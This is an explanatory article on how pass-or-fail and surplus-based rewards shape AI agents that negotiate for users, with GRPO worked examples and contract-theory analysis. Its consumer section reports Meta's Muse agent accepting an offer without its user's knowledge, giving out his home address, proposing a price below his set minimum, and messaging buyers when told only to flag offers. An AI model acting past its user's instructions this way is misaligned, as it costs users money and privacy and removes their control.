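# Pass-or-fail and surplus-based rewards for AI agents that negotiate for a user

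## Reservation prices, surplus and two ways to score a deal

An AI negotiating agent is a program that uses a large language model to bargain with another party for a user. It writes messages and makes, accepts or refuses offers, often without consulting the user at each step. Whoever trains, tests or pays such an agent needs a rule for telling good results from bad ones. Under a pass-or-fail rule, the agent succeeds if it closes any deal the user can accept, and a better deal earns no extra credit. A surplus-based rule gives the agent a higher score the more the deal improves on one the user would barely accept.

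Suppose a user asks an agent to sell a bicycle for at least $200. The one interested buyer would secretly pay up to $300. The agent might sell the bicycle for $205, or for $280, or fail to reach a deal, or sell it for $190 in breach of the instruction. The scores come out like this:

| Outcome | Pass-or-fail score | Surplus | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $205 | 1 | $5 | 5% |
| Sale at $280 | 1 | $80 | 80% |
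| No deal | 0 | $0 | none, since no deal closed |
| Sale at $190 | 0 | −$10 | −10% |

The pass-or-fail column shows the same score for sales at $205 and $280, although the user is $75 richer after the sale at $280. This reward gives an agent little reason to hold out once a buyer has offered $205. The column also shows the same score for no deal and a sale at $190, although selling at $190 leaves the user $10 worse off than keeping the bicycle, which is worth $200 to them. A looser rule that gives one point for any closed deal would even count the $190 sale as a success.

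### The terms, for sellers and for buyers

The $200 is the seller's *reservation price*, the lowest price the seller will accept. The buyer's reservation price is the highest price the buyer will pay, here $300. The other party in a negotiation, human or AI, is the *counterpart*. In most bargaining, neither side knows the other's reservation price. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) define their game this way in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Both parties see the item, its past prices and every offer, but not the counterpart's reservation price.

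When the buyer's reservation price is higher than the seller's, the prices between them form the *zone of possible agreement*. For the bicycle, it runs from $200 to $300. If the seller's reservation price is *s*, the buyer's is *b* and they agree on a price *p*, the seller's *surplus* is *p* − *s* and the buyer's is *b* − *p*. The two surpluses add up to *b* − *s*, the width of the zone, whatever the price. A party's *surplus share* is its surplus divided by that width: (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*) for the seller and (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) for the buyer. At $280, the seller's share is 80% and the buyer's is 20%.

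So inside the zone, the price only moves money between the parties. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which has language models bargain as buyer and seller, uses the same definitions and notes that the pair together gains the full *b* − *s* if they close and nothing otherwise. It also gives a reference point, the Nash bargaining solution, which is a standard account in economics of how two parties would divide a gain. If both sides get zero from failed talks and value each dollar equally, the solution is the midpoint (*b* + *s*)/2. For the bicycle that is $250, which gives each side 50% of the surplus.

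Researchers treat deals like the sale at $190 differently. Bergemann and colleagues assign a deal beyond a party's own limit a utility of minus infinity in their formal definition, leave such deals out of the surplus share, and count them in a separate violation rate. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which language models run an online business and haggle with suppliers, includes bad deals in the average as negative terms. An average share of 40% can therefore mean different things in two papers, depending on how each handles deals beyond the limit.

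The *deal rate* is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. Surplus share alone is a poor summary because it covers only closed deals. If one agent insists on $280 and closes one time in ten, and another settles at $230 and closes nine times in ten, the first has a surplus share of 80% and the second 30%. Multiplying deal rate by average surplus share gives *overall surplus capture*, which counts a failed negotiation as zero. On this measure the first agent scores 8% and the second 27%. *E-Commerce Bench* records an agreement factor beside its surplus score because an agent could otherwise score well by taking one excellent deal and abandoning the rest. Its results give this concern some support, since the agents with the most surplus per deal were also the ones that sometimes held out until talks collapsed.

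A high deal rate is good only when some price suits both sides. If the bicycle's buyer would pay no more than $180, no such price exists and the agent should walk away. Every agreement in such a *no-deal case* breaches at least one party's limit, so the deal rate there is an error rate. Bergemann and colleagues deliberately include both situations. The buyer's limit is below the seller's in roughly 35% of the scenarios their simulator generates. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation test for language models, also separates cases with overlapping limits from no-deal cases. *Used Car Salesbots?* draws its prices so that the buyer's limit is always higher, which suits a study of how agents split a surplus but cannot test whether they walk away when no acceptable deal exists.

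A *target price* is the price the user hopes for. The bicycle's owner may hope for $280 and still prefer $205 to keeping the bicycle. People often confuse the target price with the reservation price, which changes the score. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a simulated purchase in which a buyer "hoped to spend $500" on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000, and the agent agreed to $900. The article treats the $500 as a budget, which the purchase breaches by $400. If $500 had been only a target and $1,000 the limit, the same purchase would have passed with a surplus of $100. An agent given only one number has to guess whether it is a target or a limit.

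### What agents bargain over for consumers

Until recently, this was almost entirely confined to simulations. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent for the general public that can negotiate for its users, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Meta describes the benefit in terms of surplus, "selling a car for more, lowering a bill", but gives no figures in the announcement. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in the first month and a half, according to Meta's count, reported in NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026).

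Many of the examples in the press reports involve recurring bills and refunds. NEPM's story follows Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, whose agent cancelled one subscription by phone and negotiated another down, saving him about $500 a year. After a shop refused him a price match on some shirts, Muse also suggested wording for a one-time exception, and he got $54.11 back. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, Muse offered to ring the columnist's internet provider and ask for the retention team, the staff who try to keep customers from leaving. Muse had already found a cheaper, similar plan from the same provider. That plan shows where a reservation price comes from in practice. Because the columnist can switch to it, he gains nothing from a "discount" that leaves his bill above its price.

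Some users have agents negotiate bigger matters, such as healthcare costs. Wajo's founder told CBS News for *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that people use the company's agent, Fo, for this, and that human assistants are on call because such negotiations are complex.

Second-hand sales are the closest match to the bicycle example. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. It accepted an offer on a keyboard without his knowledge and gave the buyer his home address. By Robb's account in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, it was a lowball offer on an item he had listed for only 15 Canadian dollars. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reported a more relevant error with another item. Muse seems to have suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had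 set, and Meta acknowledged the mistake. If a buyer had accepted, Robb would have sold below his minimum, as in the $190 sale, but by a larger amount.

A seller of vacant land in Los Angeles had told Muse to flag any offers or negotiations to him, but woke to find that it had sent the message "$1" to a dozen buyers for plots that typically go for $20,000 to $100,000. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* reports Meta's explanation that similar messages came from a display error that has since been fixed. If that explains this case too, the episode had nothing to do with how the agent weighs prices. These anecdotes show that consumer agents now bargain with real money and sometimes ignore a limit, but not how often they succeed or fail.

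### Three places where a criterion enters

A developer can use a criterion as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model plays many complete negotiations, each called a *rollout*, and a formula turns each result into a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. A *binary criterion* gives a reward of one if the price meets the threshold, usually the reservation price, and zero otherwise. A *surplus-sensitive reward* rises with the surplus captured above the reservation price.

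A criterion can also serve as the score in an evaluation, which measures what the model did without changing the model. The evaluation need not use the same formula as training. For example, scoring a model trained on a binary reward by its surplus share would show whether it had learned to settle at $205.

The instruction or fee can also set a criterion when somebody uses the agent. "Sell it for at least $200" is a pass-or-fail instruction because it sets a minimum price but no goal of exceeding it. "Get as much as you can, and never go below $200" keeps the limit and adds a surplus goal. The fee affects the incentives of the company behind the agent, which might earn a fixed sum per sale (pass-or-fail) or a cut of everything above $200 (surplus-based).

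Bergemann and colleagues' system includes evaluation metrics, a training reward and instructions to the agents. Their prompt gives each agent its reservation price, the formula for its utility and some tactical advice, such as opening with an aggressive offer. They calculate surplus share, deal rate and violations from the simulator's log, and use the same simulator to supply the reward when they train smaller models. In the evaluation, five commercial and open models received the same prompt template and took part in 15,000 negotiations against one another. Differences in instructions therefore cannot explain any gap between those models. The comparison also provides little evidence about rewards, because the models differ in size, data and nearly everything else about their training. Few experimenters have isolated the effect of a reward by changing it while holding everything else constant.

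### Why pass-or-fail scoring is common

Checking a deal against a threshold only requires comparing two numbers, which fits the way developers already train language models. Much of the recent progress in reinforcement learning for these models came from mathematics and programming, where, as Bergemann and colleagues note, rewards are binary (correct or incorrect) or nearly so. A negotiation with a minimum price looks like a similar task.

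Scoring a deal first requires establishing what the agents agreed. In ordinary chat, "$250" may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by having agents submit offers and acceptances through separate commands and use free text for persuasion. Once the log contains a definite price, computing the surplus is no harder than checking whether the price meets the threshold.

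The other attraction of a binary criterion is that it does not require the counterpart's limit. This argument can seem stronger than it is, because surplus in dollars doesn't require that limit either. With the user's limit at $200, a sale at $280 brings a surplus of $80, whatever the buyer would have paid. Only the surplus *share* requires the buyer's $300 limit, and it shows how large the gain was relative to what was available. The $80 is 80% of the available surplus if the buyer would have paid up to $300, but only 10% if the buyer would have paid up to $1,000.

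The designer of a simulation knows the scale because they set both limits. For a second-hand listing posted at $400, Bergemann and colleagues' procedure takes $200 as the item's low price, draws the seller's limit between $120 and $180, and draws the buyer's between $80 and $420. *E-Commerce Bench* stores each supplier's floor in a record. There is no such record of a stranger's limit on Facebook Marketplace.

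Users are in the same position, and they also tend to rely on thresholds. NEPM mentions agents that watch a price for weeks and alert the user only when it drops below a preferred point. A user whose price meets the threshold can't easily see what a better negotiator would have got. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came unusually close to showing this. The company had its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel versions of one marketplace, only one of which led to real exchanges. A broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $65 when the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented the seller, and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Anthropic doesn't give the owner's limit, but if it was $30, both sales would pass a threshold test.

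Across the experiment, participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who were represented by each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the weaker model's set of trades. Those rankings covered everything a person bought and sold, so taste in goods may explain some of them. Still, a company that judged its agents by how fair customers thought their deals were would have found nothing wrong with the $38.

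## What a pass-or-fail reward teaches an agent to do

Suppose the buyer of the bicycle has offered $210. The agent can accept, or it can counter at $250, which the buyer would take with probability 0.8. If the buyer refuses, the talks end without a sale.

Under the binary criterion, accepting scores 1 because $210 is above the owner's $200 limit. Countering has a 0.8 probability of scoring 1, if the buyer agrees, and otherwise scores 0, so its average score is 0.8. An agent that maximises its expected score therefore takes the $210. But accepting earns a surplus of only $10, while countering earns $50 if the buyer agrees, or $40 on average. An agent scored on surplus would counter, as most owners would want it to.

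### When countering pays

A buyer who refuses a counteroffer may leave or may keep the earlier offer open. Let *s* be the seller's reservation price, *p* the buyer's current offer (at or above *s*) and *q* the higher price the agent could ask for. The buyer accepts *q* with probability *a*, and the talks collapse with probability *c*. Otherwise the buyer refuses *q* but stands by *p*, and the agent accepts *p*.

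Under the binary criterion, accepting is worth 1 and countering is worth 1 − *c*. In surplus, accepting is worth *p* − *s* and countering is worth *a*(*q* − *s*) + (1 − *a* − *c*)(*p* − *s*). Subtracting one from the other shows that countering earns more surplus when

*a*(*q* − *p*) > *c*(*p* − *s*).

The left side is the expected gain from a better price, and the right side is the expected loss of the surplus already on offer. For the bicycle, the gain is 0.8 × $40 = $32 and the loss is 0.2 × $10 = $2.

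Under the pass-or-fail reward, countering scores 1 − *c* regardless of how much the agent asks for (*a*) or how likely the buyer is to agree (*q*). It therefore scores less than accepting if there is any risk of collapse, and the two tie if *c* is zero. Even at a 1% risk, the agent accepts and gives up a probable $40.

But an agent scored on surplus doesn't keep countering indefinitely. If the buyer had offered $245, a counter at $250 with the original odds would have an expected gain of $4 and an expected loss of $9, so the agent should accept.

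The criterion also affects what the agent asks for before it has an acceptable offer. Suppose the agent must name one final price and believes the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $300. The chance of a sale at price *q* in that range is then (300 − *q*)/200. The binary criterion rewards only the chance of a passing sale, so the agent's best price is the lowest one that passes, the owner's limit of $200. At that price the item sells half the time and the owner earns no surplus. Expected surplus is highest at $250, where the item sells a quarter of the time and the owner's surplus averages $12.50 across all attempts. An agent that maximises a binary score may therefore propose the owner's limit without any pressure from the buyer.

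These results are calculated for an agent that maximises its reward perfectly. Training adjusts a language model in small steps towards a higher score, and how those steps affect the price it negotiates depends on the training algorithm.

### How GRPO turns prices into updates

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to its probability. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities. After each rollout, the algorithm compares the score with a baseline and makes the tokens the model wrote more likely if the score was above it and less likely if it was below.

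Some algorithms train a second model, called a critic, to predict the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same question and takes the baseline from the group's own scores. Each output *i* gets an *advantage*

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

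A positive advantage makes the output's tokens more likely, and a negative one less likely. Bergemann and colleagues use groups of eight rollouts in their bargaining simulator. All rollouts in a group share the same item and pair of reservation prices, so the algorithm compares different ways of bargaining in one situation.

In this example, the owner's limit for the bicycle sale is $200 and the buyer's is $300. Eight rollouts close at $205, $210, $215, $220, $230, $240, $260 and $280. Under the binary criterion, every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero. Under surplus share, the rewards run from 0.05 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.325 and a standard deviation of about 0.245. The table gives the resulting advantages. Its last two columns show what happens if the two rollouts with the highest prices end without a deal.

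| Price reached or sought | All close, binary | All close, surplus share | Top two collapse, binary | Top two collapse, surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $205 | 0 | −1.12 | +0.58 | −0.74 |
| $210 | 0 | −0.92 | +0.58 | −0.37 |
| $215 | 0 | −0.71 | +0.58 | 0.00 |
| $220 | 0 | −0.51 | +0.58 | +0.37 |
| $230 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.58 | +1.11 |
| $240 | 0 | +0.31 | +0.58 | +1.86 |
| $260 | 0 | +1.12 | −1.73 | −1.11 |
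| $280 | 0 | +1.94 | −1.73 | −1.11 |

When all eight negotiations close, the binary reward gives the model no information about price. Rewarding surplus share makes the model more likely to repeat the behavior that led to $280 and less likely to repeat the behavior that led to $205.

When two deals collapse, the binary reward does produce an update, but all six passing deals get the same +0.58. The agent learns to avoid whatever preceded the two failures, and the update reinforces selling at $205 as strongly as selling at $240. Surplus share penalizes the $205 sale as well as the two collapses, and it most strongly reinforces the $240 sale, the best price that held.

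*OR Else* (2026), a paper on the loss functions used in such training, points out that the estimate varies with how one computes the group's standard deviation. The table uses a divisor of eight, as Bergemann and colleagues do. Dividing by seven, the other common choice, would shrink the range in the third column to between −1.05 and +1.81 but leave the zeros unchanged.

### When nearly every negotiation passes

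Developers have seen the zero-advantage problem in other tasks. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the number of prompts with uniformly correct answers kept rising during training, so fewer prompts contributed to training. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same effect in agents that use software tools, and calls such cases "zero-variance prompts".

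*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), which also used groups of eight, found mixed results in only about 34% of groups when training its smallest model. Most of the rest were all wrong. For larger models, the mixed share was 44% to 49%, and more of the discarded groups were all correct. The formula also applies to bargaining, but these percentages don't, because they come from tasks with correct and incorrect answers.

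If each negotiation rollout passes with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all eight in a group pass about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). At a 98% pass rate, this rises to about 85%. These pass rates are realistic, since the five models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament closed between 86% and 98% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible, depending on model and role. Uniform groups are even more common if some situations are easier than others. A binary reward would therefore give a competent agent no signal in most of its training negotiations, including those where it sells a $300 bicycle for $205 every time.

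*DAPO*'s remedy is to keep sampling and filter out every prompt whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. This makes sense for a mathematics problem, because a model that always solves it has little left to learn from it. In a negotiation with a pass-or-fail reward, the filter would discard the situations in which the agent reliably closes a deal but could still get a better price.

The remaining groups have a large effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains that dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantages in groups where nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. With seven passes and one failure, each pass gets an advantage of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. As the deal rate approaches 100%, an agent trained on the binary reward learns mainly from the few negotiations that end without a deal.

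### Equal scores do not favour bad deals

A binary reward does not train an agent to sell cheaply. An agent that already sells the bicycle for $280 and never loses the buyer also gets an advantage of zero in every rollout, so the reward does not change its behaviour. Setting the threshold above the reservation price would only raise the price from which all deals score the same.

Firm bargaining can help an agent close a deal and so pass. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, OpenAI's o3 had both the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate in each role. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price and then conceded quickly enough to close. As a buyer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and had the lowest surplus share and the lowest deal rate. The tournament did not test rewards, but if asking for more made deals more likely to close in some setting,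 a pass-or-fail reward there would reinforce asking for more.

The prediction that a binary agent drifts towards the user's limit therefore needs something else to break the tie between passing deals.

### What breaks the tie

The risk of collapse is the most direct candidate for breaking the tie. If holding out for $280 loses the buyer once in twenty attempts and settling at $205 never does, the binary reward favours $205. Some rewards add a penalty for failure, which strengthens the effect. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers with a reward that deducts 0.3 when no deal closes. Adding that deduction to a binary reward would lower the score for countering the $210 offer from 0.8 to 0.74. Under a surplus-share reward with the same deduction, countering would still score higher than accepting, at 0.34 against 0.10.

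Training also updates one set of weights across many situations, so what the agent learns in one can change how it acts in others. If a buyer's limit is $215, an agent that insists on $230 fails, and the update discourages insisting. The agent may then insist less with a buyer who would have paid $300. If every rollout with that buyer passes, the binary reward doesn't correct this.

Some experimental evidence supports the step from failed talks to softer demands. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with GRPO on a reward based on surplus share, with failed talks scoring zero. Early on, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. Between the 12th and 20th training steps its offers were so low that sellers walked away, and over the next ten steps it raised them. Later it found ways to open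 low again and still close about 90% of the time, which the surplus term rewarded. The experiment had no binary version, but the reward formula implies that with a binary reward, lost deals would have pushed the buyer's offers up in the same way, without any term rewarding it for lowering them again.

Penalties for time or length can break the tie even if no negotiation collapses. Tabacof and Joglekar's reward applies no penalty for the first nine of twelve rounds, then deducts an amount that grows to 0.05 by the last round. With this penalty added to a binary reward, a sale at $205 in round nine would score 1 and a sale at $280 in round twelve would score 0.95. GRPO magnifies this small difference because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven rollouts sell at $205 in round nine and one sells at $280 in round twelve, the slow one gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if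 it had collapsed. Under surplus share, the same penalty has little effect, because the slow sale scores 0.75 and the quick ones 0.05.

Tabacof and Joglekar rewarded their sellers for the value of the deal. They set the penalty for delay before training and never varied it, so their results don't isolate its effect. Delay can also matter without a penalty if the number of rounds is limited. Bergemann and colleagues end negotiations after ten rounds and Liu and colleagues after six, and an agent still bargaining at the limit gets no deal.

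Details of the algorithm can have a similar influence. The version of GRPO that Bergemann and colleagues use divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens, so if two deals have the same +0.58, each token in the shorter one is reinforced more strongly. This would give quick acceptance an edge. However, *OR Else* cites work on a variant called Dr. GRPO that found a bias towards longer responses in the standard method, so the direction of the net effect in bargaining is unclear.

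### Habits from earlier training

If nothing else breaks the tie, the model's starting habits decide which passing deal it makes. Two mathematical results bear on this. Many training setups subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy under such a penalty:

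π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/β).

Here π₀(*y*) is the original model's probability of producing output *y*, *R*(*y*) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If two outputs have the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their relative odds are the same as in the original model.

Suppose that before training the agent sells for $205 in 50% of negotiations, sells for $280 in 10%, and fails in 40%. A binary reward makes both kinds of sale more common at the expense of failure, but keeps the ratio between them at five to one. If training removed all failures, the agent would sell for $205 about 83% of the time and for $280 about 17%. The deal rate would rise from 60% to 100%, but the average price of a closed deal would still be $217.50. A surplus-share reward instead multiplies the odds of selling for $280 rather than $205 by exp(0.75/β). When β is 0.5,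 that factor is about 4.5, which makes the two prices nearly equally common. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) would shift the odds further toward $280.

Without a KL penalty, the outcome may be much the same. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training (the family of methods that includes GRPO) with a binary reward converges to the perfect-scoring policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence. One condition is that the available policies form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also available, which is an idealisation for a large neural network. Both proofs also concern a single response with a fixed reward. In a negotiation, the counterpart's replies affect the result, and if holding out carries any risk that talks collapse, it no longer scores perfectly. Applying these results to bargaining is therefore an inference that goes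 beyond the proofs.

A model's habits before training are easier to observe. Before Liu and colleagues trained their buyer model, it tended to open close to its own limit. In one example, it could spend up to $56 on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. It opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it went straight to $56, leaving itself no surplus. A pass-or-fail reward would have given that purchase the maximum score. Early acceptance like this is widespread enough to need its own tests.

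The origin of this habit is less certain. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, attribute it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common stage of training in which people's ratings of responses supply the reward. They say raters prefer polite and cooperative answers, so the resulting models concede too readily and favour closing deals over surplus. This is plausible, but they support it by citing earlier work on agreeable chatbots rather than by comparing models with and without that stage.

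### The missing comparison

A direct test would train two copies of one model against the same counterpart, giving one a pass-or-fail reward and the other a reward based on its share of the surplus. The three groups that trained bargaining agents (Bergemann et al., Liu et al. and Tabacof et al.) all used rewards that include the user's gain, so none of them tested a pass-or-fail reward.

Both halves of the comparison would be necessary, because a drop in price under the binary reward alone would prove little. Bergemann and colleagues' models lost surplus share during reinforcement learning even though surplus share was part of the reward. They attribute this to the reward, which can be positive when the agent closes a deal but gives it nothing for surplus when it walks away, even when walking away was right. A bias towards closing can therefore appear under either kind of reward, and only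 the difference between the two copies would measure how much the binary criterion adds. If the deductions here are right, the binary copy should close about as often as the other, at prices near those it started with or closer to the user's limit. If its prices rose as far as those of the copy trained on surplus, the deductions would be wrong for that setting.

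## When to pay for clearing a threshold and when to pay a share

The bicycle's owner could try to prevent cheap sales by raising the threshold. Suppose the owner's reservation price is still $200, but the agent now scores one for any sale at $260 or more and zero otherwise. The agent then has a reason to turn down $205, because accepting it would score zero. Economists have long studied whether to pay a bonus for reaching a target or a share of the result. They mostly had managers, salespeople and borrowers in mind, so their conclusions apply to a trained model only where their assumptions do.

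### Moving the threshold to $260

The table compares three scoring rules for the agent in the earlier example, which must name one final price to a buyer whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $300. It then repeats the comparison for a weaker market, where buyers' limits run only from $100 to $240.

| Scoring rule | Limits up to $300: price asked | Chance of sale | Average surplus | Limits up to $240: price asked | Chance of sale | Average surplus |
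|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at $200 | $200 | 50% | $0 | $200 | 29% | $0 |
| Pass at $260 | $260 | 20% | $12.00 | no price can pass | – | – |
| Surplus | $250 | 25% | $12.50 | $220 | 14% | $2.86 |

In the stronger market, the $260 threshold does almost as well as scoring the surplus. In the weaker one, it gives the agent no guidance because no buyer will pay $260. Whoever sets a threshold has to know roughly what buyers will pay and revise the threshold when that changes. Under the surplus rule, the agent still has to learn what buyers will pay, but the rule can stay the same.

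Even in the stronger market, 60% of the buyers who would pay the owner's $200 minimum would not pay $260. If a buyer with a limit of $240 makes a final offer of $235, accepting would leave the owner $35 better off than keeping the bicycle. But the agent scores zero whether it accepts or walks away, as it would for any offer from $200 to $259.

The agent may even give up a good offer for a small chance of passing. Suppose a buyer offers $250, and a counteroffer of $260 has a 5% chance of being accepted and otherwise ends the talks. Countering raises the agent's expected score from 0 to 0.05 but lowers the owner's expected surplus from $50 to $3.

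The same thing happens in training. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, which closed at prices from $205 to $280, only the sales at $260 and $280 now pass. GRPO gives each of those two an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six −0.58. The update discourages the $240 sale as strongly as the $205 sale, and it would discourage a collapsed negotiation by the same amount. If the buyer's limit were $250, all eight rollouts would fail and the model would learn nothing from them. A threshold low enough for every rollout to pass would have the same effect.

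Above $260, the agent's reward again does not depend on the price. Raising the threshold is therefore a bet that most of the attainable surplus lies just above it.

### What Innes's contract pays above the threshold

In economics, the principal–agent problem is how to get someone to act in another's interest. The principal is the person who benefits from the work, here the bicycle's owner. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe it as designing contracts that keep self-interested agents from shirking when everyone already knows what the principal wants. Contract theory usually assumes that the agent prefers to exert less effort and that the principal cannot observe how much the agent exerts.

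*Limited Liability and Incentive Contracting with Ex-ante Action Choices* (Innes, 1990) studies an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money for a project. The investor can observe the project's revenue but not the entrepreneur's effort. Both are *risk-neutral*, meaning they care only about their average payoff. The entrepreneur has *limited liability*, so she can lose the project's revenue but nothing more. Innes assumes that higher revenue is always stronger evidence of high effort.

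Under these assumptions, the best contract gives the entrepreneur all the revenue if it exceeds a cutoff and nothing if it falls short. With this "live-or-die" contract, an entrepreneur who ended slightly below the cutoff could add a little of her own money and collect everything. Innes therefore added the condition that the investor's receipts must never fall as revenue rises. The best contract then becomes ordinary debt, in which the investor receives a fixed repayment and the entrepreneur keeps the rest.

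For the bicycle, a contract of this kind might give the owner the first $60 of surplus and the agent everything above that. The agent would earn nothing on a sale at $255, $5 at $265 and $20 at $280. Innes's contract has a threshold, but unlike a pass-or-fail reward, which stays fixed once the threshold is cleared, it gives the agent every additional dollar.

The threshold in Innes's model exists because the investor needs repayment and the entrepreneur has limited liability, meaning she cannot promise to pay out of her own pocket. Neither condition applies when a developer trains a model. Rewards are numbers that the developer can assign without spending money, and they can be negative, as in Tabacof and Joglekar's deduction for failed talks. A standard result for risk-neutral parties is that, without limited liability, the agent should make a fixed payment and keep the full return. The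 equivalent training reward is the surplus minus a constant. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the constant has no effect and the reward is the surplus. Without limited liability, which does not hold in training, Innes's model therefore favours a surplus reward.

Risk neutrality carries over better, because reinforcement learning trains an agent to raise its average reward. But a risk-neutral agent with Innes's contract may gamble if it can choose how much risk to take, an option his basic model leaves out. Suppose a buyer offers $262, and a counter at $280 has a 20% chance of being accepted and otherwise ends the talks. An agent that keeps everything above $260 earns $2 by accepting and $4 on average by countering. Countering cuts the owner's expected receipts from the surplus from $60 to $12. A company's shareholders and lenders have the same conflict, long recognised in finance, because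 shareholders gain most if a risky project succeeds and lenders bear much of the loss if it fails.

The best shape of pay also depends on which outcomes effort affects most. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) gives a complete solution for risk-neutral parties with limited liability. The solution depends on a ratio that measures the return to motivating the agent in each state of the world. If the ratio rises as circumstances improve, the best contract is debt, so the agent's extra earnings come from the best outcomes. If the ratio falls, the best contract is a bonus with a cap. For an agent selling bicycles, this suggests that pay should keep rising at high prices when skill mostly affects how much a keen buyer pays. A cap does less harm when skill mostly affects whether a reluctant buyer will pay an acceptable price at all.

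### Levin's one-step bonus

*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) gives a result much closer to a pass-or-fail reward. Levin studied employers and workers who deal with each other repeatedly and cannot take a dispute over a bonus to court. The employer pays a promised bonus only because breaking the promise would damage a valuable relationship, so the value of that relationship limits how large a bonus the employer can credibly promise.

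Levin found that when effort is hidden and both parties are risk-neutral, the best contract pays the worker a fixed bonus if performance exceeds a cutoff and no bonus otherwise. This is because the employer can only promise a limited bonus. If the limit is $1,000, the incentive is strongest when the employer pays the full amount for every result that is better evidence of effort than of shirking. Paying only part of it for a moderately good result would weaken the incentive.

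The limit that produces the single step in Levin's model doesn't apply to a training algorithm, because the software computes the reward and applies it, so there is no promise to break. Multiplying every reward by ten also leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. The bonus in Levin's model is also meant to cover the agent's private cost of effort, whereas a language model will produce another counteroffer whenever its training has made one likely. The developer instead needs a reward that distinguishes good counteroffers from bad ones, and a single step discards most of the information about price.

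Levin's account better fits the relationship between a user and the company behind the agent. A user cannot easily verify surplus but can renew a subscription if satisfied and cancel it if not, which works like a bonus with a single cutoff. If users notice better prices as little as the participants in Anthropic's Project Deal did, a company that depends on renewals may gain little from making its agent bargain harder.

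### Targets that the other side can see

A threshold can also change what the counterpart does. If the buyer knows that the seller's agent earns nothing below $260, the buyer has reason to believe the agent when it refuses $250. A buyer with a limit of $300 would rather pay $260 than lose the bicycle. If the owner bargained in person, the buyer might expect a concession, because any price above $200 suits the owner.

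Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a suitable contract with an agent lets a principal commit to actions the principal would not otherwise take. A principal is always better off if only that principal can do this. When both sides can, they may end up worse off. For example, if the seller's agent earns nothing below $260 and the buyer's agent earns nothing above $240, no price pays both agents, and the buyer and seller lose the $100 they could have divided.

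*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1990; journal version 1991) shows that when both sides choose contracts and everyone knows what they are, any Pareto-optimal outcome of the game can become its only equilibrium. For the bicycle, every price from $200 to $300 is Pareto-optimal, because neither side can gain without the other losing. Two agents whose targets were both exactly $250 would have good reason to settle there. The theorem shows how targets can coordinate the two sides, but not that setting a target gives one side an advantage. That advantage comes from the older argument about commitment.

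The agents' pay in that theorem depends on the principal's payoff and, as Merzoni explains, stops changing once that payoff reaches the target. He argues that the result would therefore not hold under moral hazard, where an agent chooses actions that the principal cannot control. A wide range of actions would earn the same pay, so the pay would give agents no reason to choose one of them over another. A binary reward has the same weakness above its threshold.

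The other side must also be sure that the principal will not secretly change the contract. If the buyer makes a final offer of $250, the owner would gain $50 by telling the agent to accept, so a buyer who expects this has no reason to offer more. Merzoni considers a ban on renegotiation a strong requirement in many settings, since it can force people to keep an agreement they both want to change. He cites later work in which hidden contracts keep some strategic value, but only under narrower conditions.

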